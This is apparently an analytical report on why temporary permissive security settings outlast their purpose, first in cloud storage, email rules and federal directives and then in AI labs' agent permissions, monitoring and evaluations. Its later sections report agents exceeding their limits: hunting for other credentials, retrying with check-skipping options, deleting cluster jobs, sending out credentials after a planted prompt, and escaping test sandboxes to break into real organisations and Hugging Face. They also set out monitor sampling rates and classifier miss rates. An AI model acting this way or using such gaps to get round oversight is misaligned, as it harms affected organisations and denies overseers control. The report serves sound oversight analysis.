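The storage change did not affect existing buckets, as AWS stated at the time. The share of protected buckets can therefore rise without anyone closing an old one. Suppose a company has 100 buckets, 27 of them without a block. If it adds 29 new buckets, all blocked by default, the unprotected share falls from 27% to 21%, even though the 27 old buckets still have no block. Datadog found the same drop in a year.

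How quickly a new default spreads depends on how often people replace the systems it covers. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and 1,000 buckets when the defaults change, and each year it replaces 40% of the remaining old servers and 5% of the remaining old buckets. After three years, 22% of the original servers (0.6³) and 86% of the original buckets (0.95³) would still have the old setting. This may partly explain why IMDSv2 kept spreading while the storage block levelled off, because companies rebuild servers fairly often but keep stored files for years.

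The oldest systems are the most likely to have no owner anymore, and so to contain the forgotten settings that a new default was meant to prevent. Anyone evaluating such a change, including an AI lab's new network default, should check how many old systems remain as well as what share of all systems comply.

Deadlines have the opposite weakness, because they cover systems that exist on the day but not those that people create later. *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, shows this effect on the federal directive. Of the 83 agencies GAO examined, only six met all of the directive's email and web requirements on every domain in October 2018. By May 2019 three more did, but three had fallen out of compliance, so the total was still six. GAO explains that agencies keep adding systems, and one misconfigured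 system at the time of a scan can put the whole agency out of compliance.

That measure is strict, because an agency fails if even one domain out of hundreds is noncompliant. In the same scans, agencies were between 83% and 99% complete on each separate requirement. Still, the pattern suggests combining a default for new systems with a deadline for old ones. AWS could also have turned on the block for existing buckets that nobody had made public, which should have interrupted nothing. It could then have given owners of public buckets a year to confirm that they still wanted them public.

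### A date, a measurable state and the power to refuse

The changes varied in whether they set a date, what they required and who could turn away a system that didn't comply.

| Change | Date | State required | Who could refuse a system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal email directive | October 2018 | "Reject" on every domain | Nobody, though DHS scanned and applied pressure | From under 10% to between 62% and 74% of domains in a year |
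| Google and Yahoo's email rules | 2024 | Any DMARC record | The email companies | Many more records, over half of them not enforcing in 2026 |
| SELinux on Android | Each release | Enforcing mode, with some permissions forbidden | Google, through certification | From no kinds of process to all of them in two major steps |
| IMDSv2 | None at first | None at first | Only the customer | 7% of servers after three years, half after six |
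| Storage block | April 2023 | Block on for new buckets | AWS's software, until the customer turns the block off | 73% of buckets in 2023, 79% in 2024 |

Setting a date seems to matter, since IMDSv2, the only change without one, had the slowest start. But it also had no required state and nobody to enforce one, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the date.

The evidence is clearer on which state to require. The email companies set a deadline and could refuse mail, but most records still protect nobody because the companies required only a record. A rule should require the protection itself, and outsiders should be able to check it. DHS could read every agency's policy in public records. For three other directives that GAO reviewed, it relied on what agencies reported, partly because its scans could not reach inside their networks.

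A deadline may work even if whoever sets it can't block those who miss it. DHS could not stop an agency from sending email, but most federal domains reached "reject" within about a year. Regular scans and monthly reports to another department may have put enough pressure on public bodies. A phone manufacturer with a product to launch would probably care more about failing certification than about a reminder.

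### The case against forcing a change

A regulator or supplier that sets a deadline rarely knows what depends on the old setting. CISA warns that email authentication can block legitimate messages, especially those sent through mailing lists or automatic forwarding. The intended recipients may never learn that anyone sent them. Some programs could not use IMDSv2 without changes, and AWS warned customers that they might have to rewrite scripts before the storage default changed.

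The DMARC study gives a rough idea of how often tightening goes wrong. In the most common sequences of changes, about 2,040 domains started with reports alone and moved to a policy that at least quarantines failing mail. About 80 of them (4%) had returned to reports alone by the end of the eight-month study. Länge and colleagues don't say why, and some owners may have had reasons unrelated to lost mail. These owners chose when to tighten, and reversals could be more common among organisations that must meet someone else's deadline.

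Gradual enforcement reduces the damage. DMARC lets a domain owner apply a policy to a percentage of failing messages, and CISA describes a plan from Google that starts by quarantining 1% of them and works up in 12 steps to rejecting them all. An owner who has forgotten about a newsletter service then loses a few messages instead of thousands. But an attacker can get around a partial policy by sending more emails, so an owner who stops halfway leaves another temporary permissive setting in place.

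Some organisations can't comply with a deadline because their vendors control the setting. The federal directive also told agencies to disable 3DES, an outdated encryption method, on their mail servers by 13 February 2018. More than 50 agencies depended on email vendors that did not let them turn it off. DHS granted an exception in September 2018, seven months after the deadline. GAO found that DHS had not consulted other agencies early enough when preparing its directives, and earlier consultation might well have revealed the problem in time.

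The exception was better designed than most. *Temporary Policy Exception for BOD 18-01*, a DHS memorandum by Manfra, required each agency to name the vendor responsible, estimate if possible when the problem would end, and describe its safeguards until then. Once DHS announced that a vendor had a solution, the agency would have 30 days to disable 3DES. But the exception had no fixed end date, so an agency whose vendor never acted could keep it indefinitely. One vendor began to retire 3DES in February 2019 without a firm date for finishing, and at the end of April seven of the 12 agencies that GAO studied closely were still affected.

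## Predicting how agents' permissions will grow inside AI labs

AI labs have begun to give permissions to agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools, such as running commands or changing files. Labs now use agents for much of their own work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 at work in research, training and security "in settings both with and without human operators". Anthropic deployed the model internally before releasing it, so any problem with its permissions could appear on the company's own systems first.

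The people who set up these agents face the same pressures that loosened older systems, and a lab could check the predictions that follow. Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, because it has published unusually detailed accounts of its ordinary internal use. This makes its mistakes easier to find, but doesn't show that it makes more of them than other labs do.

### What the record predicts

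An agent's access will probably grow unless something removes it automatically, because engineers hear about missing permissions but not about surplus ones. Growth alone would not confirm this prediction, since agents are also doing more work. A better test would be to track every permission a lab gives its agents in one month and measure what share are still active three months after the task has ended. If that share is as low where people remove permissions by hand as where permissions expire automatically, the prediction is wrong.

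People who have to approve each of an agent's actions will probably check them less carefully over time. A developer who answers a hundred prompts a day is in much the same position as the manager with 600 access rights to review. Developers will probably come to approve nearly everything, and then stop the prompts by granting a standing permission. Evidence that people catch dangerous actions as often after six months of prompts as in their first week would count against this prediction.

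Exemptions made for research will probably outlive the research. A team that studies how a model misbehaves may need to run it without its usual safeguards, and research projects often fade out instead of ending on a fixed date. If a lab's register of exemptions showed that most closed within a few weeks of the last experiment, without forced expiry, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

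The newest uses of agents will probably have the least monitoring, because an engineer can try a new way of running agents in an afternoon, while the monitoring team may need weeks to cover it. This prediction is wrong if tools less than three months old have as much monitoring coverage as older ones.

### From approving each action to approving almost all of them

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run code on a developer's computer. At launch, the agent could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Users accepted 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. The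 share of prompts that users rejected therefore fell from 7% to 3%, although many new users joined in the meantime and may have behaved differently from the earlier ones.

Careful users could also have an approval rate this high, because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they are willing to refuse when they stop to read.

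Anthropic also commissioned a test similar to planting fictitious entries in an access review. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

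The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own at risk, so engineers would probably catch more on their own systems. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Still, the threefold drop within a single session is the best direct evidence that attention decays as predicted.

Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

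That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither reason shows that the user caught a dangerous action, and an interruption may come too late to stop a deletion. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was also a very heavy user and may have differed from other users from the start.

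Less supervision can also be a reasonable response to a better agent. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Some of the missing interventions may have been unnecessary. A lab could check this by planting dangerous commands in its own engineers' sessions, as the vendor did with the testers.

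### From approval to standing permission

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run commands without asking, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed the agent to run anything written in a language such as Python, which in practice also lets it run any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. These figures describe Anthropic's users in general, and its own staff may behave differently.

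The rules closely resemble the wildcards that developers write into cloud policies. A developer who gets tired of approving Python scripts one by one allows all of them, and the rule stays in a settings file after the project ends.

Anthropic responded by replacing the human approver with a separate model called a classifier. In auto mode, the classifier checks most of the riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person. Auto mode is now the default for Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, and staff told the programmer Willison that "almost every single person uses auto mode".

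The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the vendor's study. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases from Anthropic in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every prompt, but the vendor's study suggests that few people do.

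The prediction was right that careful approval would not last, but Anthropic ended up with an automated check instead of the predicted unrestricted permission. This took deliberate work by a company that was measuring the problem and had a product to sell. Without an automated check, people tend to choose the unrestricted option. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because approval prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks altogether.

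Auto mode also leaves the old rules in the settings file. It suspends the broadest ones while it is running, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer who allowed all Python commands for a project in March and moved to auto mode in August still has the March rule. Offering to delete such rules after a few months in auto mode would get many of them removed with little effort.

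### Access that Anthropic would once have refused

Agents' access inside Anthropic has grown. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now "routine". The company says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but a failure could now do more damage. As agents became able to do the work of a person or a team, the company also had more to lose by not using them.

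This is a deliberate risk with stated reasons, so it is weak evidence that people forget to remove permissions. A lab that carefully reviewed every grant would also have given its agents more access as they improved. Testing the prediction requires knowing how much of the access agents received for particular tasks was removed when those tasks ended, and Anthropic has not published this.

Vaughan's work on NASA is a reason to examine deliberate decisions too, because each increase in access can become the precedent for the next. To check for this, Anthropic could give last year's objections to engineers who have not seen the later approvals and ask which objections the new safeguards address. If the engineers can match most objections to a specific safeguard, the standard has changed for good reasons. If they can only point out that nothing has gone wrong yet, precedent accounts for much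 of the change.

### Old instructions that switched the checks off

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises the clearest case of a leftover setting, which comes from Anthropic's report of the same name. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked computers) that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with an option that skips all permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs (programs running on the cluster).

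Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the employee's use of AI or the sub-agents, and the company learned of them only because of the deletions. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of such clusters.

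Anthropic calls the instructions "legacy", which shows that they were old but not that anyone meant them to be temporary. A sub-agent working unattended has nobody to answer its permission prompts. Before auto mode, a user who wanted an agent to run without interruption had to either confine it to a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what it can reach) or skip the permission checks. Sandboxes took work to configure and could not be used for tasks that needed wider access. Whoever wrote the instructions may therefore have chosen the only practical method at the time. If so, the setting resembles Microsoft's old test environment, to which newer rules were never applied.

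The setting was a line of text telling an agent how to start other agents, so a list of roles and permissions would not have included it. Such text takes effect every time an agent reads it, so the permission stays in force without anybody deciding to renew it. Anthropic warns that agents carry more and more material between sessions, including memory and instruction files, and that an attacker's text could persist there. An engineer's outdated text can persist in the same way. Labs should therefore search instruction files for options that disable checks, just as companies search code for passwords.

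### Whether the contractors' filter exemption was temporary

The August report also disclosed a much larger exemption. Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that might help someone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the outside contractors who rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

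The cause was a flag, or marker on the traffic, that Anthropic intended only for internal use. The flag switched off the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. Anthropic later had a model review every message the contractors had sent. Excluding conversations from its own teams and deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, 62 conversations needed a closer look. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in them.

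The exemption was most likely a mistake, in which a setting meant for staff also covered outsiders. It does not appear to have been temporary, because the filters had never run on the contractors' traffic, so nobody loosened them for a project and then forgot to restore them. It still lasted eleven months, partly because the flag removed the evidence that might have revealed it. Anthropic's February report did not treat the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. The company now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

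The prediction that research exemptions outlive the research therefore has no direct support yet. The old instructions on the cluster do not confirm or refute it, since their original purpose is unknown. Anthropic could test the prediction with records it probably has. Its February report covers a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and a process for vetting users exempted from the biology filters. For each such exemption, the company could compare when the work ended with when the access ended.

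### Where the monitoring is thin

Anthropic checks samples of its internal traffic after the fact, using models that look for misbehaviour. ai.rud.is gives the rates from the August report:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from common agent tools | Output only | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
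| Consequential actions from common coding tools | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A consequential action in a common coding tool is 125 times as likely to get fuller checking as an action in an unusual tool. If the monitor samples each action independently, it has only an 18% chance of sampling any part of a 100-action run in an unusual tool. Its chance of sampling the one action that does the damage is 1 in 500. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

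These rates fit the prediction but don't establish it, because a tool can be uncommon without being new, and Anthropic may have sensibly concentrated its monitoring on the most heavily used tools. Testing the prediction would require knowing when each tool came into use and when monitoring reached it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that monitoring has since expanded to most other internal use of agents, which will make later gaps easier to date.

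Monitoring and safeguards have lagged behind new uses of AI elsewhere too. Anthropic built Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, to run code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the agent from the rest of the user's system. Customers' security teams then discovered that their monitoring software could not detect what happened inside it. At Amazon's retail business, a briefing note about a series of outages listed new uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the contributing factors (quoted in Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026).

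Amazon could also use its new sign-off rule to test whether reviewers become less careful over time. It could plant a few harmful changes among those awaiting approval, count how many the senior engineers catch in the first month, and repeat the test a year later.

### Agents use the access they have

A leftover permission in ordinary software often does no harm for years, because nothing uses it until an attacker arrives or somebody makes a mistake. But an agent may come across the permission while looking for ways to finish its task.

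An outage at AWS shows the risk, although its cause is disputed. In mid-December 2025, one of AWS's two regions in mainland China had a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows customers their cloud spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that such agents received the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers had not required a second person's approval, which was normally necessary.

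Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Peer review is a natural remedy for excessive access, so it fits Amazon's explanation well enough, although The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding such safeguards afterwards is hard to square with blaming the user.

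The two accounts are largely compatible. If Amazon is right, the engineer's role was too broad, probably by mistake, and the agent acted within it. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment too, but might have been less likely to choose that repair. Comparing how often people and agents with equal permissions take destructive steps on similar tasks would settle this, but nobody has published such a comparison. The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

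Anthropic's internal records include several similar attempts. One agent hit a sign-in error and began searching settings files for other credentials. Another failed a safety check before a release and tried again with an option that skips the check. A third was asked to arrange read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the third attempt, and Anthropic designed it to block the others.

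Agents don't try every open path. These cases come from records of misbehaviour, which leave out the many tasks that went normally. But agents do so many tasks that rare behaviour can still matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month, meet an obstacle in 1% of them, and in 1% of those try a leftover permission that nobody meant them to use. That makes one attempt a month, and a check that misses 17% of such attempts would let through about two a year. An engineer who did 100 tasks a month and behaved the same way would make one attempt in about eight years.

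This also makes usage logs a less reliable guide to which permissions to remove. If an agent once used an administrator's permission to look up a bill, a tool like Netflix's Repokid would count that as use and keep the permission. For agents, a lab needs to compare each use with the assigned task, much as Rippling does for its staff.

### Why an agent's access may be easier to withdraw

An engineer who inherits an old migration role hesitates to delete it because something unknown might break. Wrongly blocking an agent's action often does much less harm. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way or asks the user. A lab can therefore remove a permission its agents may not need and see what happens, at least where no live service depends on those agents.

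Tightening agents' access may be riskier than expanding it, because an agent that is refused one route may try a more dangerous one. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. A lab that tightens its agents' access should therefore close the most dangerous routes first.

Labs can also issue access for a single task. Each Cowork session gets its own limited token, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's access. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes agents whose identities hold only the permissions for one job. Such agents keep permissions from old jobs, as the bank employees did, only if someone reuses their identities. Requesting the same access every morning is no burden for an agent, but it might be for the people who approve the requests, so routine approvals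 would need to be automatic.

An agent's permissions will depend heavily on whether it has its own identity. If it borrows its user's permissions, as Amazon's employees described, nobody can narrow the agent's access without also narrowing the engineer's. The agent can also use any credentials the engineer has left accessible. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that told it to send out the colleague's cloud credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Claude could not have sent the credentials without access to them. Anthropic has not decided whether agents should generally have their own identities, inherit their users' permissions, or combine the two.

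Software can log every command an agent runs, which should make drift easier to find. But in both of Anthropic's incidents, records were missing along with the control. The company could still investigate the contractors' chats because it had kept the transcripts, whereas it could not confirm what the sub-agent on the cluster had been trying to do. Logging should therefore have its own switch, so that an exemption from another control cannot turn it off.

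## Judging whether a lab has closed what it left open

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during security tests. Anthropic and OpenAI then announced long lists of repairs. Outsiders can check whether a leftover setting caused each incident, and compare the repairs with practices that worked or failed elsewhere.

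### Three tests that could reach the internet

Before releasing a model, labs test how well it can break into computers. The model attacks a practice target inside a sandbox, and the lab switches off the safeguards that would normally stop it, to measure its full ability. During the test, the sandbox has to prevent much of the harm that those safeguards would prevent in a released model.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in an environment belonging to a partner company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the environment had a live connection, which Claude models used to get into several real organisations' systems. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection.

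The earliest known case dates from January 2026 and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, so the partner's tests had a live connection, at least some of the time, over about six months. The transcripts contained the evidence throughout, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of them after each evaluation. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the incidents either. Anthropic started the review because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the review and identified three incidents on the second.

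The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some others that also had internet access. Anthropic found the omission in August, while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained the January incident, but the July announcement had dated the earliest case to April. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other kinds of test, and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

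According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI enabled internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped enabling access as standard. A network scan would have found an open connection at both AISI and Irregular, but only AISI had opened its connection intentionally.

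OpenAI's tests had no direct internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company let agents install software from an internal package service. This was both convenient and a precaution, because agents did not have to contact public download sites themselves. However, the service could reach the internet and had flaws that were unknown at the time. In May, agents began using it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.

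OpenAI also did not monitor the agents' written reasoning during these tests, although it monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents. Switching off a block lets a lab measure what a model can do, but a monitor that only records would not have interfered. The flag on Anthropic's contractor traffic had a similar fault, because it switched off recording as well as filtering.

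OpenAI gives the dates of the main decisions in its technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant the messages were.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop.
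- Late on 4 July, heavy use by agents made the package service crash. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and took the service offline.
- By 7 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and withdrawn a credential that many workloads shared. It then restarted the tests.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. By then agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

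Agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, 54 days before OpenAI began permanently stopping the tests. Two earlier signs of excess access had not led OpenAI to stop the tests, but it took the service offline within a day of an outage. This fits the pattern in older systems, where people fix failures but leave overly permissive settings in place.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the history as OpenAI missing warning signs and failing to act on them. The two failures need different remedies. OpenAI needed a way to get the late-May observation to people who could recognise its importance. The June alert did reach responders, who understood where the activity came from and let it continue, so they needed a rule for when to stop it.

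| Question | Anthropic's partner | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gave access? | A live internet connection | A live internet connection | A package service with its own connection |
| Purpose | None | Standard practice, reason not given | Installing software |
| Who knew? | Neither company | The institute | OpenAI knew of the service, but not its flaws |
| What ended it? | A review after another lab's disclosure | A change in standard practice | A security alert |
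| Class | Mistaken | Deliberate | Deliberate, with unknown flaws |

### Which predictions the incidents support

These incidents mainly involved unnoticed openings and software flaws, plus one deliberate policy. None is a clear case of a temporary permissive setting that stayed in place. The labs had switched off safeguards for tests that were still running, so the incidents don't show that research exemptions outlive the research. They also don't show that agents kept access from finished tasks. The closest example of a leftover setting is the old instructions on Anthropic's cluster, but their original purpose is unknown.

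The incidents partly support the prediction that labs monitor the newest uses of agents least. Anthropic concedes that its earlier security work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". But Anthropic had run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025, so they were not a new use. Both labs seem to have monitored their largest uses first, such as coding, regardless of how new those uses were. A better prediction would be that labs monitor least outside their main line of work, especially where another company runs the environment.

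Fixing the permissive settings would solve only part of the problem. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. By September, it had concluded that the models were too ready to believe they were in a simulation and too willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, which is a good reason to judge the fixes to the settings separately from the problems with the models.

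### Less standing access and a closed network

Anthropic began two of its repairs in April, three months before the review, so they were not a response to the incidents. It judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, so it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left their usual work for a time.

One result is that fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic gave no counts. The reduction could come from a single clean-up, like the investment bank's review, or from automatic expiry, as at Segment. If it came from a clean-up, the accounts will probably build up again. Anthropic could show which it was by publishing the number of such accounts each quarter and the share whose access has an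 expiry date.

Anthropic's computing clusters also now block all outbound traffic by default, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If Anthropic applied this to every cluster it already had, the change goes further than AWS's storage change, which left existing buckets alone. But a closed network needs a list of permitted connections, and temporary settings will now collect in that list.

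OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a service that did. An exception that permits a service therefore also covers everything that service can reach. OpenAI's new rules address this by denying high-risk workloads both direct and indirect internet access, except through a controlled service that supplies stored copies of internet content. They also call for two separate layers of network isolation, so that a single flaw should not be enough to give a workload access. Other research workloads can get live access case by case, and each case is an exception that needs an owner and an end date.

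OpenAI lists these measures under "Changes made" but describes many of them as still in progress. In late August it was still narrowing outbound access and building a tool to halt tests across the company. Microsoft's report on its network isolation has the same ambiguity. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating how many of its research clusters already meet the new rules.

Anthropic's April work would not have closed the connection at Irregular, because that environment belonged to the partner. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including running cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and verifying this before each evaluation.

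Those are the right requirements, but the email mandates suggest that most organisations will do little beyond what somebody checks. Anthropic has more power than the Department of Homeland Security had over federal email, because it supplies the models and can withhold them. It could require an automatic connection test at the start of every run and refuse to serve the model if the test reaches the internet, which would take far less trust than a signed commitment.

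### A month without changes to training environments

Anthropic's best-designed repair deals with a different kind of system, the environments it uses for reinforcement learning. This method trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success, and each set of tasks runs in its own environment. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating or contained impossible tasks. Anthropic also found that misconfigurations had exposed some models' private reasoning to training, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It attributed other faults to messy code that had accumulated.

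In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process while the environments' owners tested and repaired them. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after repair. Every repaired environment had to pass certification before another training run could use it.

Unlike Chrome's removal campaign or AWS's storage default, Anthropic's freeze blocked new faults while the company searched for old ones. Flagged environments then needed certification to return, so they stayed out if their owners did nothing.

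The result depends on how many faulty environments get through the new review. Suppose a lab has 1,000 environments, repairs the 100 that are faulty, and then adds 100 a month without retiring any. If three faulty ones get through each month, the lab will have 100 faulty environments again in just under three years. If ten get through each month, that will take ten months.

Anthropic admits that some faulty environments get through. Its human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false positives, which kept faulty environments in training longer than necessary. The same error kept the Microsoft storage link active for longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It could measure the effect by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of dismissals without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

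### Cutting off the internet with no date for its return

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, which the company considered much less severe. In some, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including those of US government agencies, when it should not have. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that Anthropic found these cases during the review it had begun in July, and that it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

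A ban on live internet connections in all internal evaluations is stricter than the practices Anthropic announced in August, which covered cybersecurity tests and allowed internet access where a test required it. Compliance can also be checked, because an evaluation either has a live connection or does not. And because the ban covers every internal evaluation, it doesn't depend on staff correctly guessing which ones are dangerous.

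It is less clear when the ban should end. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), it ends when Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, while according to Сизов, it ends when Anthropic is confident of that control. Either way, Anthropic decides whether the condition is met, even though it wants to resume online testing. Pressure to reopen the connection will grow, because some skills, such as searching the web, are hard to test realistically without it. Somebody will probably first restore the connection as an exception for an urgent test, and that exception could easily become standard practice.

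A measurable condition would be harder to interpret loosely. Anthropic could plant out-of-scope actions in test runs and count how many its monitors stop. If the monitors stopped all 30 actions in 30 independent attempts, Anthropic could be about 95% confident only that the miss rate is below roughly 10%. Stopping all 300 in 300 attempts would lower that limit to about 1%. The planted actions would have to be as hard to detect as real ones, and outsiders should help choose them.

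Anthropic's own results show that a monitor can do well on average and still miss the most worrying case. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the July incidents. But other monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Auto mode's classifier, which does not read the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

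### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI's monitors now page security staff and researchers. For the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, staff could let a test continue unless they saw a reason to stop it.

Aviation's repair deadlines, like OpenAI's rule, make stopping the normal outcome. But aviation doesn't leave the decision to the team that missed the deadline, while OpenAI leaves it to whoever answers the page. That person is expected to stop the test, but nothing stops it automatically. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests when nobody responds, which would make the rule much stronger at night.

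The rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June. Responders had already worked out that the activity was real and came from a test, so they could not have called the alarm false. But they evidently did not think it was serious enough to stop, and might not have put it in the most severe category. OpenAI was still developing its definitions of severity in August. Any unauthorised internet connection from a closed test should count as severe, whatever the agent does with it.

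OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate tests it on a case OpenAI had already studied. Unannounced drills with unfamiliar behaviour, similar to the drill Cloudflare used to test its emergency access, would provide better evidence.

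Too many false alarms would weaken the rule. If staff receive five severe alerts a week and four are false, they will learn to expect a harmless explanation and may accept a poor one as the 30 minutes run out. OpenAI should track how many alerts lead to a pause and how many dismissals a later reviewer overturns.

Restarting work may need a stricter rule than stopping it. In July, OpenAI blocked the known flaws and resumed testing within about two days of opening the incident. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Less than 36 hours later, agents had found another way out. A few failed attempts show that particular routes are closed, but they are weak evidence about untried ones. OpenAI plans to specify who can approve a restart. That person should first require a sustained, closely supervised attempt to break out, which Anthropic now recommends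 to its partners before an evaluation.

### Whether the repairs have held

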